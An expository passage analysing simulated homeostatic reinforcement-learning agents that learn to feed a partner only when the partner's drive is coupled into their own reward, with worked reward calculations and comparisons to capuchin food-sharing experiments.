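# Helping among simulated agents whose reward includes a partner's homeostatic state

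## Homeostatic agents and the four conditions compared

A homeostatic agent is a simulated agent rewarded for keeping an internal variable, such as its energy, close to a target value. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a survivable range. Since 2024, a few researchers have placed pairs of these agents in small simulated worlds where one has food and the other depends on it, to study when the first will feed the second. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) was the first of these studies. It used two settings to represent the difference between knowing that someone is in need and being troubled by it. One setting controls whether an agent can observe its partner's energy, and the other controls whether the partner's energy counts in the quantity the agent has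 to regulate. Agents learned to feed a partner only when the second setting was on. Judging how much this result shows requires a little mathematics about how the agents work.

### Reward as a return to the setpoint

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as standing at the left end of a corridor with food in hand. It takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards given less weight. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Yoshida and Man set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

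The agents learn by proximal policy optimization, which improves the policy through many updates and limits how much each one can change it. The policy is a neural network with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next so the agent can act on what happened earlier. The networks are tiny, with 16 hidden units in the simplest environment and 64 in the most complex.

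In most reinforcement learning the designer attaches reward to events in the outside world, such as winning a game. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out as an account of animal motivation, derives the reward from the state of the agent's own body. Each internal variable has a setpoint, its target value. The drive, D, is a number, zero or more, that grows as the internal state moves away from the setpoint. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

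r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale. When the drive rises, the reward is negative.

The value of food to a homeostatic agent depends on how hungry the agent is. In the corridor world of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), energy has a setpoint of 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. Each time step uses 0.003 units of energy, and a meal adds 0.1. An agent with an energy of −0.5 has a drive of 0.25. If it eats, its energy rises to −0.403, its drive falls to about 0.162, and it receives a reward of 8.76. If it does nothing, its energy falls to −0.503 and it receives a reward of −0.30. If an agent is already at the setpoint, the same meal raises its energy to 0.097, which increases its drive and gives a reward of −0.94.

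Because each reward is a difference between two drives, the rewards partly cancel when added up. Over an episode that never ends, the discounted sum comes to

β[D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)]

The agent cannot change D_0, the drive it starts with, so it can only keep the rest small, which is a weighted average of its future drive. It also cannot gain by starving itself to get more reward from eating later, because the penalty for the rise in drive comes before the reward for the fall, and the later reward counts for less. Keramati and Gutkin proved a similar equivalence between seeking reward and keeping the body stable in their own framework.

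### Vulnerability

Yoshida and Man want a homeostatic agent to have a vulnerable body as well as a number to hold steady. By vulnerable, they mean that the agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". An underfed animal, for example, is too weak to forage well and so becomes hungrier.

Man had already built such a system with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. After classifying a digit, the network could "ingest" it or leave it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it, so misreading a digit could damage the network's ability to read digits. The researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits during training.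 At 500 swaps per pass through the data, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while this vulnerable network kept improving. With no swaps, the vulnerable network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Man and colleagues also criticise earlier "homeostatic" systems, in which the designer programmed the system to keep an arbitrary number within a range, but nothing about how the system worked depended on that number.

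The food-sharing simulations meet this standard to different degrees. In the most elaborate one, a two-dimensional field, an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move until its partner brings food. In the two simpler environments, low energy only brings the simulation closer to stopping and restarting, without limiting what the agent can do.

### Observation and coupling as separate settings

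In the simpler environments the two agents have fixed roles. The Possessor has access to food and can eat it or pass it on. The Partner depends on the Possessor and can do nothing for itself. Left alone, the Possessor regulates its own drive, D_possessor. Homeostatic coupling adds the Partner's drive to it:

D = D_possessor + w·D_partner

The coupling weight w sets how much the Partner's drive counts relative to the Possessor's. Yoshida and Man use 0.5, so a given drive in the Partner counts half as much as the same drive in the Possessor. The reward formula does not change, but the Possessor now receives reward for any fall in the combined drive.

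Crossing the two settings gives four conditions.

| Condition | Label in the papers | What the Possessor observes of the Partner | What enters the Possessor's drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled baseline | none | nothing | its own state |
| Observation-only | cognitive empathy | the Partner's energy | its own state |
| Coupling-only | affective empathy | nothing | its own state and, with weight w, the Partner's |
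| Full | full empathy | the Partner's energy | its own state and, with weight w, the Partner's |

A single decision shows what the coupling term does. Keep the corridor numbers, put the Possessor next to the Partner with food in hand, and let the Possessor's energy be −0.2 and the Partner's −0.6. The rewards for the next step are then:

| Action | Reward without coupling | Reward with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
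| Eat | 2.94 | 2.76 |
| Pass | −0.12 | 5.23 |

The Possessor earns more by eating without coupling and more by passing with it. Observation does not change the reward in either case, because it affects only what the network receives as input. If the two agents' energy levels are swapped, so that the Possessor is the hungrier one, the coupled Possessor earns more by eating (10.64) than by passing (1.11). These are one-step sums. A trained policy also takes account of what follows, but the incentives run in the same direction.

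Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as one between the agents' energy states, but their equation joins the agents' drives. The Partner's hunger therefore changes the Possessor's reward but not its energy. In the coupling-only condition, the Possessor cannot sense the hunger that affects its reward. Training can still teach it that passing food tends to increase its reward, but the trained agent cannot tell when the Partner is hungry and can at most rely on its memory of when it last passed food. In the full condition the Possessor can observe the Partner's hunger, so if observation is useful for anything in these simulations, it should be useful for deciding when to pass food.

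*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) uses the same sum, with the coupling weight written as λ, but differs in two ways. Its drive counts only a shortfall of energy, so a surplus carries no penalty. It also uses a hand-written planner instead of training by reward. The planner simulates sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome for the agent's own internal state.

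The main measure in the studies with learned agents is episode duration, the number of time steps before either agent's energy fails and the simulation restarts. A Possessor that feeds only itself therefore produces short episodes.

The labels "cognitive empathy" and "affective empathy" come from psychology, where they mean much more than the conditions they name in the table. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* gives the usual definitions, in which cognitive empathy is the ability to imagine and infer what another feels, and affective empathy is being directly affected by another's emotional state and coming to match it. A Possessor in the basic observation-only condition doesn't imagine or infer anything, because the program supplies the Partner's energy as a number. Coupling adds a term to the Possessor's drive but doesn't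 make it match an emotion. Descriptive names are safer, so the psychological ones appear below only where a paper's own usage matters. Sanyal is equally wary of them and disclaims any finding about empathy, altruism or consciousness.

### The capuchins behind the mesh

The Possessor and Partner arrangement comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal's experiments on brown capuchin monkeys. For *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins* (1997), he put pairs of adults into a test chamber with a mesh partition between them. One monkey had cucumber pieces for 20 minutes, then the other had apple slices for 20 minutes. Food crossed the mesh in both directions. Among females, the more food a monkey had let her partner have in the first period, the more she tended to get back in the second.

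That pattern could arise simply because some pairs get on well, so both members sit near the mesh and tolerate losing food. To test this, de Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, put 16 pairs of females through the procedure six times each, now with apple first and carrot second. On days when the first monkey let more food go than was usual for that pair, the second let more go in return. A stable friendship cannot explain such day-to-day changes within a pair. De Waal proposed that a tolerant attitude in one monkey brings out a tolerant attitude in the other, which is a simpler explanation than the monkeys keeping accounts.

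Yoshida and Man cite this work as research on the altruism of monkeys, but the original findings fit that description poorly. In the earlier study's 9,896 food interactions, active giving made up 0.3% of the transfers. Mostly the monkey without food reached through the mesh and collected pieces that the owner was holding or had dropped. Owners carried whole pieces to the mesh and left them there most often when nobody was on the other side. When both monkeys had food, they stayed further from the mesh the better their own food was. De Waal preferred the term "facilitated taking" to "sharing". No monkey was in need, since the colony had unlimited water and monkey chow.

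The simulations reverse much of this. The Partner cannot reach for food, so it gets only what the Possessor actively gives it, and it can run out of energy altogether. The roles never change, so the Partner can never return a favour. The capuchin work contributed only the layout, two individuals with the food on one side, and offers no evidence that anything like a coupled drive motivates the monkeys. A later paper, *Giving is self-rewarding for monkeys* (De Waal, Leimgruber and Greenberg, 2008), comes closer to the question of motive. Eight female capuchins chose between an option that rewarded only the chooser and one that also rewarded a partner, and they systematically favoured the second. But the chooser got her reward either way, whereas a Possessor that passes its food goes without it.

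### Proposals for vulnerable machines

The simulations also draw on an argument about robots. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that the common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves open whose goals they are. A living thing has an overriding goal of its own, which is to stay alive. They proposed using soft robotics to build machines with the same goal, and suggested that such machines could have an equivalent of feeling and would work better across a range of environments. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, where Damasio works, explains that the machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance.

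Man and colleagues raised the worry about machines that look after themselves in 2022. They reported that the 2019 proposal's answer was to give such machines further feelings, so that they could comprehend the self-interest of others and thus have empathy. Taken literally, comprehending others' self-interest is closer to the observation-only condition than to coupling.

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Man and Damasio co-authored, takes a firmer position. It argues that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing the appropriate response while neglecting affect, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour, in which an agent understands another's pain but is indifferent to it. The paper concludes that artificial agents need to be vulnerable and fully empathic to be safe. Damasio later told Crable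 that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which nearly describes a coupled drive.

The 2023 paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It makes one claim about vulnerability and another about affect, and either could be true without the other. The four conditions bear on the claim about affect, in a very reduced form, because they vary whether another's need enters the agent's own regulation. They do not test the claim about vulnerability, because the body is the same in all four conditions within each environment, and nobody has compared a coupled agent that hunger can disable with one that it cannot. If anything, the simpler environments are evidence against the need for vulnerability, since coupled agents help there even though hunger never impairs them.

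Most of the evidence comes from three studies. In their 2024 workshop paper, Yoshida and Man trained agents under the four conditions in three environments and found that food-passing emerged only with coupling. In their extended 2025 paper, they added agents that had to infer the Partner's energy from outward signs, and again found helping only where that estimate entered the drive. In April 2026, Sanyal repeated the comparison with the hand-written planner, reproduced the difference between observation and coupling, and showed how it depends on the coupling weight and on the energy agents use to stay alive.

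## Whether seeing a partner's need is enough

The food-sharing environment, the smallest of the three that Yoshida and Man built, is simple enough to solve on paper, and their trained agents behaved much as the solution predicts. The solution also shows that the reward in the observation-only condition ruled out helping before any training, which limits what the result can show about whether seeing a partner's need leads to helping in general.

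### The food-sharing experiment

Neither agent moves, and each has an energy state that is either High or Low. An agent in High falls to Low with probability 0.1 at each time step, then stays Low until it gets food. The Possessor must choose between two actions, EAT and PASS, at every step. EAT sets the Possessor's energy to High, and PASS sets the Partner's to High. Food never runs out, but no action feeds both agents. Both energy states start at random, and if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the environment restarts.

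These are the rules in the 2025 paper. The main text of Yoshida and Man's 2024 version misprints the effect of PASS, so that both actions feed the Possessor, with no conflict between them. In that version's appendix, PASS feeds the Partner.

Yoshida and Man define the drive as −ln P, where P is a preference of 0.95 for the High energy state and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is 0.051 in High and 2.996 in Low. With only two states, it cannot be an ordinary distance from a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin had already pointed out that a drive can take the form −ln P, with P as the probability of finding the organism in a given state, so that a state in which a healthy animal is seldom found has a high drive. Only the gap between the two values, ln 19 or 2.944, affects the agent's choices. Leaving out the scaling constant β, a Possessor receives a reward of 2.944 when it goes from Low to High and −2.944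 when it falls back.

The network receives only the energy states as input. Yoshida and Man trained it for 25,000 time steps, repeated the training 20 times, and capped episodes at 2,000 steps.

The uncoupled Possessors rarely chose PASS, and their episodes did not get longer with training. The observation-only Possessors gave similar results. Under both coupled conditions, the Possessors sustained both agents and episodes became long. In a 1,000-step test run after training, the coupling-only Possessors passed food frequently. The Possessors in the full condition were more selective, and passed food to a Low Partner more often than the coupling-only ones did. The 2024 paper describes them as passing only when the Partner was Low, while the 2025 paper says more cautiously that they passed more frequently when it was Low.

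One of these measures, the number of times the Possessor passed food while the Partner was Low, is easy to misread because it is about the same in the coupling-only condition as in the two conditions without coupling. Yoshida and Man explain that a coupling-only Possessor passes so much food that its Partner is seldom Low, which leaves few occasions to count. An uncoupled Possessor's Partner is Low much of the time, but the Possessor hardly ever responds, so the count is similar.

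### The best action in each state

Yoshida and Man use a diagram of the environment's transitions to argue that a Possessor concerned only with its own energy should always eat. After EAT, the Possessor is always High at the next step. After PASS, a High Possessor has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low, and a Low one always stays Low. They do not extend the argument to the coupled Possessor, but their rules give enough information to do so. The next table shows the expected drive one step after each action, first for the Possessor alone and then combined with the Partner's at w = 0.5. It assumes that the Partner's drive takes the same two values as the Possessor's. Lower numbers are better for the agent.

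| Possessor | Partner | Own drive after EAT | Own drive after PASS | Combined drive after EAT | Combined drive after PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.224 | 0.371 |
| High | Low | 0.051 | 0.346 | 1.549 | 0.371 |
| Low | High | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.224 | 3.021 |
| Low | Low | 0.051 | 2.996 | 1.549 | 3.021 |

EAT is better for the Possessor's own drive in every row, and the Partner's state doesn't change the numbers. Yoshida and Man add that this holds whatever the probability of falling to Low, which is true unless that probability is zero. In that case, a High Possessor would risk nothing by passing, so the two actions would tie.

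Coupling changes the best action in only one row, where the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, the Partner stays Low, which adds w × 2.944 to the combined drive. If it passes, the Partner recovers, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low in that step, which adds 0.1 × 2.944 on average. PASS is therefore better when w exceeds 0.1. When both agents are Low, the Possessor should feed itself first for any w below 1, because its own hunger has more weight than the Partner's. It will be High at the next step and should then pass.

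A Possessor that looks further ahead needs even less coupling. The benefit of a passed meal lasts until the Partner next falls to Low, while the risk to the Possessor lasts a single step, since it can eat at the next one. With Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted time that the Partner spends High after a meal is about 9.2 steps, so the threshold drops from 0.1 to 0.1/9.2, or about 0.011. For any weight between that value and 1, the best policy for a Possessor that sees its Partner is to pass the meal when it is High and the Partner is Low, and to eat otherwise. The experiment's weight of 0.5 is about 45 times the threshold, so the results can show that coupling makes a difference but provide very little evidence about how much is needed.

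Under this policy, neither agent stays Low for more than two steps, so neither reaches the ten-step limit and every episode runs to the cap. If the Possessor always eats, the Partner falls to Low after ten steps on average, and the episode ends ten steps later. The Partner starts Low in some episodes, which brings the average length to around 15 steps.

### Feeding with and without sight of the Partner

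The coupling-only Possessor can go only by its memory of when it last passed food, and its best policy follows from how the odds change after that. Let q be the probability that the Partner is Low now. If the Possessor eats, the Partner will be Low at the next step with probability q + 0.1(1 − q). If a High Possessor passes, the Partner will certainly be High, and the Possessor itself will be Low with probability 0.1. At w = 0.5, PASS is better when

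0.5[q + 0.1(1 − q)] > 0.1

which means when q is above 1/9. Right after a PASS, q is 0. After one EAT it is 0.1, just short of the threshold, and after two it is 0.19. A Possessor that looks one step ahead should therefore pass at every third step. Looking further ahead makes it more generous, again because a passed meal goes on doing good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to alternate, eating at one step and passing at the next.

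Neither schedule appears in the papers, but both explain the over-feeding that Yoshida and Man observed. The table below shows what each policy would produce over a long run.

| Policy | PASS per 1,000 steps | Of these, to a Low Partner | Time Partner is Low | Time Possessor is Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full condition, best policy | 91 | 91 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Coupling-only, alternating | 500 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
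| Coupling-only, every third step | 333 | 63 | 9.7% | 3.3% |

As in the reported results, the full condition has far fewer passes overall but more passes to a Low Partner. An alternating Possessor gives nine meals out of ten to a Partner that is already High. This hurts the Possessor, because it does not feed itself on any step when it chooses PASS.

With coupling in place, a Possessor that can see its Partner lowers the avoidable part of the combined drive from 0.221 to 0.161 per step. All of that gain goes to the Possessor, which is Low less than a fifth as often as under the alternating policy. The Partner does slightly worse, because a Possessor that can see waits until the Partner is hungry, while one that cannot see feeds it in advance. So in this environment, observation makes help more efficient without making the Partner better fed. This result depends on the weight being below 1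 and on hunger doing no harm beyond the step in which it occurs.

### Whether observation could have produced helping

Yoshida and Man's result supports the general lesson that seeing need is not enough to produce help, but only if the observation-only Possessors had a fair chance to help.

The observation-only Possessors had perfect information, with no noise or delay. Helping was also easier to discover than it might be in an environment where an agent has to fetch food and carry it somewhere, because PASS is one of only two actions. An untrained network usually chooses among its actions more or less at random. If a Possessor chose between EAT and PASS with equal probability, both agents would typically last for thousands of steps. Each time an agent fell to Low, the episode would end only if the Possessor fed the other agent about nine times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 512. The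 observation-only Possessors must therefore have passed food to a hungry Partner many times early in training before they learned to stop.

The difficulty lies in the Possessor's reward. Setting restarts aside for now, the reward without coupling depends only on the Possessor's own energy before and after the step, and its next energy state depends only on its current one and its action. Whenever both conditions hold, information about the Partner provably cannot change the best policy.

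Write s for the Possessor's own state, s′ for the state that follows, and V_k(s) for the highest expected reward it can collect with k decisions left. With no decisions left, V_0 is zero whatever the Partner's state. For each further decision,

V_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a of E[r(s, s′) + γV_k(s′)]

where r(s, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′, and E is the average over the possible next states given s and a. The Partner's state appears nowhere on the right-hand side. If it makes no difference with k decisions left, it makes none with k + 1, and so it makes none however far ahead the agent looks. An agent might still let its choice depend on the Partner's state if two actions were exactly tied, but in the food-sharing environment EAT is strictly better.

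So successful training could only have produced a Possessor that ignores its Partner. If the observation-only agents had kept passing food, that would have meant training had failed to find the best policy. The experiment does confirm that the learning method found that policy or came close to it. But it adds nothing to the algebra on whether seeing a partner's need can lead an agent to help, because the designers gave the agent no reason to help.

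Sanyal makes the same point about the later replication with a hand-written planner. When the coupling weight is zero, partner information cannot affect the score the planner uses to choose actions, and Sanyal concludes that "mere access without regulatory routing is inert in this controller". Sanyal explicitly leaves open whether observation could support helping in richer systems.

It is still unclear whether seeing a partner's need makes monkeys share more. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025), in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, used the same mesh arrangement that inspired the simulations. One tufted capuchin got banana, carrot or nothing for three minutes, while a transparent or opaque partition separated it from another monkey. The other monkey then got 150 grams of apple, which the first could reach for through the mesh for seven minutes. Over 278 sessions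 with 12 pairings, monkeys that had watched their partner go without food did not let it have more apple than monkeys that had watched it eat. They had noticed the difference, since they looked towards a partner more when it was eating. An earlier experiment by Hattori and colleagues found that capuchins shared less after seeing a partner eat. Schino and colleagues conclude that any such effect is either small and variable or sensitive to the details of the experiment.

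They also observe that every test of this kind assumes that the animal wants to relieve its partner's need. A monkey that does not adjust its sharing may be unaware that its partner is hungry, aware but indifferent, or concerned but not about one missed snack. Experimenters cannot remove a monkey's concern to test the effect of knowledge alone. In a simulation the designer sets both, so the outcome of combining perfect knowledge with zero concern is known. The comparison between the coupling-only and full conditions is closer to the monkey experiment, because concern is present in both and only knowledge varies, and in that comparison knowledge did change how the Possessor shared.

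### Restarts

The proof above left out that the Partner's hunger can affect the Possessor's future, because the episode ends for both of them after the Partner spends ten steps in Low. A Possessor that sees the Partner's energy and can use its recurrent memory to count those steps could predict the end and prevent it with a single PASS. If the end of an episode left the Possessor worse off, seeing the Partner's energy would be useful even without coupling.

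A Possessor that always eats loses no reward when the Partner fails, because reward is the fall in drive. This Possessor stays High and its drive stays at 0.051, so its reward at every step is exactly zero. The Partner's failure ends the episode, but further steps would also have given the Possessor zero reward.

Training normally adds up reward only within an episode. Counting reward after the restart as well would discourage helping. With even odds at the start, half of all new episodes would begin with the Possessor in Low, and its first meal would then earn 2.944. More frequent restarts would give it more of these first meals.

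The same restart could matter a great deal if the Possessor also received a small bonus for every step before the episode ended. It would then have a selfish reason to keep the Partner going, and even a small bonus would be enough, because passing food barely reduces the Possessor's long-run reward. A High Possessor that passes has a 0.1 chance of losing 2.944 at once, but it gets the same amount back by eating at the next step. The only net loss comes from the one-step delay, at a discount factor of 0.99, and averages 0.003. Keramati and Gutkin describe the extreme case, in which an agent that does not discount at all can make up for any deviation later and so loses nothing from a temporary one. One PASS just before the Partner's failure would extend the episode by close to 20 steps on average, even if the Possessor never passed again, so a bonus of roughly 0.0002 per step would offset the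 loss. The Possessor might well fail to learn from a bonus that small, but a larger one would be easy to learn from. Neither of Yoshida and Man's papers includes a condition like this.

The idea has a precedent in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018), which defined a homeostatic agent's objective as maximizing the probability of surviving over many steps. If a restart counted as the agent's own death, a Possessor with that objective would have to keep its Partner fed in the food-sharing environment, even if their drives were not coupled. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, later compared several homeostatic rewards for training agents in continuous movement and found that the difference in drive worked best. That is a good reason to use it for an agent looking after its own body, but in an environment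 with two agents it leaves the Possessor indifferent to the Partner's failure.

A different reward could produce the opposite result. If the agent were penalized by its current drive at every step, even a well-fed Possessor would lose 0.051 per step until the episode ended. An uncoupled Possessor would then do better if its Partner failed sooner and ended the episode. The observation-only result therefore depends on whether a Possessor that is already fed gains reward from an extra step of life, which has nothing to do with empathy. Sanyal's version removes the issue by letting the episode continue after the Partner dies.

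### Motivation beyond the agent's own homeostasis

Yoshida and Man did the first half of this analysis themselves. They worked out from the transition diagram that an uncoupled Possessor should always eat, and presented the four conditions as a search for the least that must be added before sharing appears. In the 2024 paper, they conclude that "some form of intrinsic motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis is necessary" for prosocial behaviour. This is correct for the food-sharing environment with its published reward, and the proof supports it more firmly than 20 training runs could. For engineers, it means that adding a sensor for other agents' distress to a self-regulating machine does not by itself give the machine any reason to respond to that distress. Christov-Moore and colleagues had similarly criticised artificial empathy that stops at recognising feelings, and the food-sharing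 environment is about the simplest working example of the problem.

The conclusion is less secure when stated more generally. In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man write that homeostatic agents need an additional coupling mechanism for prosocial behaviour to arise, but their experiment compares coupling only with no coupling, not with other sources of motivation. A survival bonus would also lead a Possessor to feed its Partner in this environment, because keeping the Partner alive would prolong the episode. The Possessor would also feed a Partner that could return the favour, because its own future energy would depend on keeping that Partner alive. In both cases the Possessor would care only about itself, and would use what it saw of the Partner's energy to judge when help was worth giving.

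## When helping takes travel and time

In the food-sharing environment, helping takes a single action and the Partner can never help in return. Yoshida and Man repeated their comparison in two other environments. In a corridor, the Possessor has to collect food at one end and carry it to a Partner at the other. In an open field, both agents can move and either may need rescuing. Agents again helped only when coupling was on. But the corridor requires less of a helper than the food-sharing environment does, and a rule about accidents in the field removes the selfish reason for rescue that would seem to exist when either agent can help the other.

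| | Corridor | Open field |
|---|---|---|
| Space | five positions in a row | continuous, two-dimensional |
| Agents that can act | the Possessor | both |
| Energy lost per step | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Energy gained per meal | 0.1 | 0.3 in the 2024 paper, 0.1 in the 2025 paper |
| Agents that can lose the ability to move | none | either, below −0.7 or after an accident |
| Training steps | 1 million | 20 million |

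### The corridor

The Partner stays at the left end of the corridor and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, GET, EAT and PASS. GET works only at the food, and PASS only next to the Partner. The Possessor's network receives its position, whether it is carrying food, and the energy readings that each condition allows. The drive is the squared energy level, as in the earlier worked examples. An episode ends when either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so too much food can end it as well as too little.

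Yoshida and Man trained 20 Possessors in each condition. Without coupling, the Possessors did not learn to deliver food, even when they could see the Partner's energy, and their episodes stayed short. With coupling, they learned to carry food across the corridor, and their episodes became long.

The researchers also averaged each agent's drive in a 1,000-step test. In the coupling-only condition, the Partner's drive varied widely. The researchers suggest that the Possessor fed the Partner indiscriminately because it couldn't see the Partner's energy. Histograms from a 2,000-step test support this, showing that a coupling-only Possessor fed the Partner when the Partner's energy was at many different levels.

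### The energy budget

Neither paper calculates how much time and energy a delivery takes, but the published rules are enough to work it out. A Possessor that starts at the food can collect a meal and eat it, collect another, walk four steps left, pass the food to its partner, and walk four steps back. This takes 12 steps, in which each agent loses 0.036 units of energy and gains 0.1.

One meal covers 33 steps of energy loss. In that time the Possessor needs two steps to feed itself and ten to feed the Partner, which leaves 21 to spare. The trip uses no extra energy, since an agent loses 0.003 per step whether it moves or not. It also doesn't use up the Possessor's food, since the supply has no stated limit. The Possessor therefore loses nothing by helping, as long as it makes its trips between its own meals.

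In the food-sharing environment, the Possessor gave up a meal with every PASS, so an uncoupled Possessor had a reason not to help. In the corridor, an uncoupled Possessor that has just eaten earns the same reward whether it walks to the Partner with food or stands idle at the right end. In principle, then, even a very small coupling weight would make deliveries worthwhile. The corridor shows that coupling can produce a sequence of actions that serves a partner's need, but it cannot show whether an agent will make a sacrifice.

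A Partner that starts at the setpoint and gets no food reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so episodes should last about that long when the Possessor does not help. The only available figures are consistent with this. They come from later runs in the same corridor, which also tested agents that had to infer the Partner's energy from outward signs. Observation-only episodes in those runs averaged between 295 and 368 steps, and the Possessors kept themselves alive while their Partners starved. As in the food-sharing environment, a well-fed Possessor without coupling loses no reward when its Partner's failure ends the episode.

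Constant helping would end the episode even sooner. A Possessor that repeated the 12-step cycle nonstop would add 0.064 to each agent's energy per cycle. Starting from the setpoint, it would push its own energy above 1 after 182 steps and the Partner's above 1 six steps later. The coupled Possessors must therefore have learned the route and also learned not to repeat it constantly.

### How a Possessor can feed a Partner it cannot see

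The coupling-only Possessors managed this without any information about the Partner's energy. The rules make this easier because both agents lose energy at the same constant rate, and the Partner eats only what the Possessor brings. If the Possessor delivers one meal for every meal it eats, the Partner's energy rises and falls with its own. The Possessor can then use its own energy level to judge when both of them need food.

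Its mistakes would last, though. In the food-sharing environment, a PASS set the Partner's energy to High whatever it had been before, so it erased any earlier error. In the corridor, a missed delivery leaves the Partner's energy 0.1 lower from then on, unless the Possessor happens to make an extra delivery later. Any difference between the two agents' starting energies would also last. Only a Possessor that can see the Partner's energy can detect and correct these gaps.

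Small shortfalls in feeding raise the Partner's drive a lot. On a perfect schedule, the Partner's energy would swing between −0.05 and 0.05 and its drive would average about 0.0008. If the Partner were always one meal behind, the average would be about 0.011, 13 times as high. If it were always five meals behind, the average would be about 0.25, not far below the 0.33 average for a Partner that starts at the setpoint and starves. This could explain why the Partner's drive varied so much under coupling-only training. The histograms also suggest irregular timing, since on a regular schedule every meal in a test run would arrive at nearly the same energy level.

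The episodes were still long because a Partner can be almost ten meals ahead or behind before the episode ends. Episode duration therefore separates feeding from neglect, but it is a weak measure of how well the Possessor matches its help to the Partner's need, which the drive measures better.

### Finding the behaviour by chance

An agent learning by trial and error has to stumble on a useful behaviour before training can reinforce it. In the food-sharing environment, half of all random actions fed the Partner, but in the corridor, a Possessor acting at random usually eats its food before it gets across. If EAT works anywhere and PASS has no effect away from the Partner, a Possessor that chooses among the five actions with equal probability delivers one in 89 of the meals it collects, or about one every 3,600 steps.

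The observation-only Possessors never learned to help because they were not rewarded for deliveries, not because accidental deliveries were rare. The coupled Possessors began with the same odds of making one and did learn, which shows that a million steps produced enough of them to learn from.

Sanyal later used a different corridor, with a hazard in the middle and episodes of only 18 steps, so these figures do not apply to it.

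### The open field

In the field, both agents can move around, collect food, eat it, or give it to the other when they are close enough, so neither is fixed as Possessor or Partner. An agent stranded with energy below −0.7 slowly starves unless its partner brings food. Agents lose only 0.001 units of energy per step, so one that starts at the setpoint would take 700 steps to reach −0.7 without eating. But while both agents can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that immediately drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it immobile. With two agents at risk, an accident happens about every 1,000 steps.

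The results followed the same pattern as in the corridor. Agents in the uncoupled baseline and the observation-only condition did not learn to help, and their episodes stayed short. Yoshida and Man give an example of helping from the coupling-only condition. A blue agent has run low on energy and cannot move. A red agent collects a food pellet and comes back to share it, and the blue agent regains enough energy to move.

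This one sequence does not show why the red agent brought the food. It might have responded to its partner's condition, or it might have had a habit of sharing food that happened to help at the right moment. Counting deliveries to mobile and immobile partners would distinguish these explanations. The published list of inputs does not settle the question either, because it includes a flag for whether an agent can move but does not specify which agent. If the flag describes the partner, the coupling-only condition involves some observation, since the agent can see when its partner most needs help even though it does not receive the partner's energy as a number.

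The value of a meal also affects how much a rescue helps. With the 2024 value of 0.3, one meal lifts a newly injured agent from −0.7 to −0.4, and it then has 300 steps to find food for itself. With the 2025 value of 0.1, it has only 100 steps. A late rescue might not work at the lower value, because an agent below −0.8 would still be unable to move after eating. At 0.3, a single meal lets any agent above −1 move again, and the episode ends at −1 if the field has the same limits as the corridor. A coupled rescuer with a weight of 0.5 receives a reward of about 16.5 for a prompt rescue with the larger meal and 6.5 with the smaller one. Helping should be easier to learn with the 2024 value, although coupled agents have a clear incentive to help in both versions.

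### A selfish reason to rescue

The field is the first of these environments in which a helper may later need help, so reciprocal altruism could arise there. This means giving something up to help someone who has helped you before. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an example among flycatchers, small birds that attack owls near their nests. In an experiment by Krams and colleagues, 32 pairs could help one of two neighbouring pairs against an owl. One neighbouring pair had helped them earlier and the other had not. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped them, and two stayed at their nest.

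An uncoupled agent in the field might likewise rescue its partner so that the partner could rescue it later. But with a discount factor of 0.99, agents effectively look about 100 steps ahead, and each has only about a 5% chance of an accident in that time.

An agent could still rescue its partner for selfish reasons despite the low odds, because a rescue takes little from the helper. Walking uses no more energy than standing still, and the helper may only have to put off a meal. If accidents could happen at any time, a 5% chance of being rescued would be worth a reward of roughly 1.6 to an uncoupled agent, before allowing for the delay, because one large meal after an accident is worth about 33. That could easily exceed the reward lost by making a short trip, provided the partner was sure to return the help.

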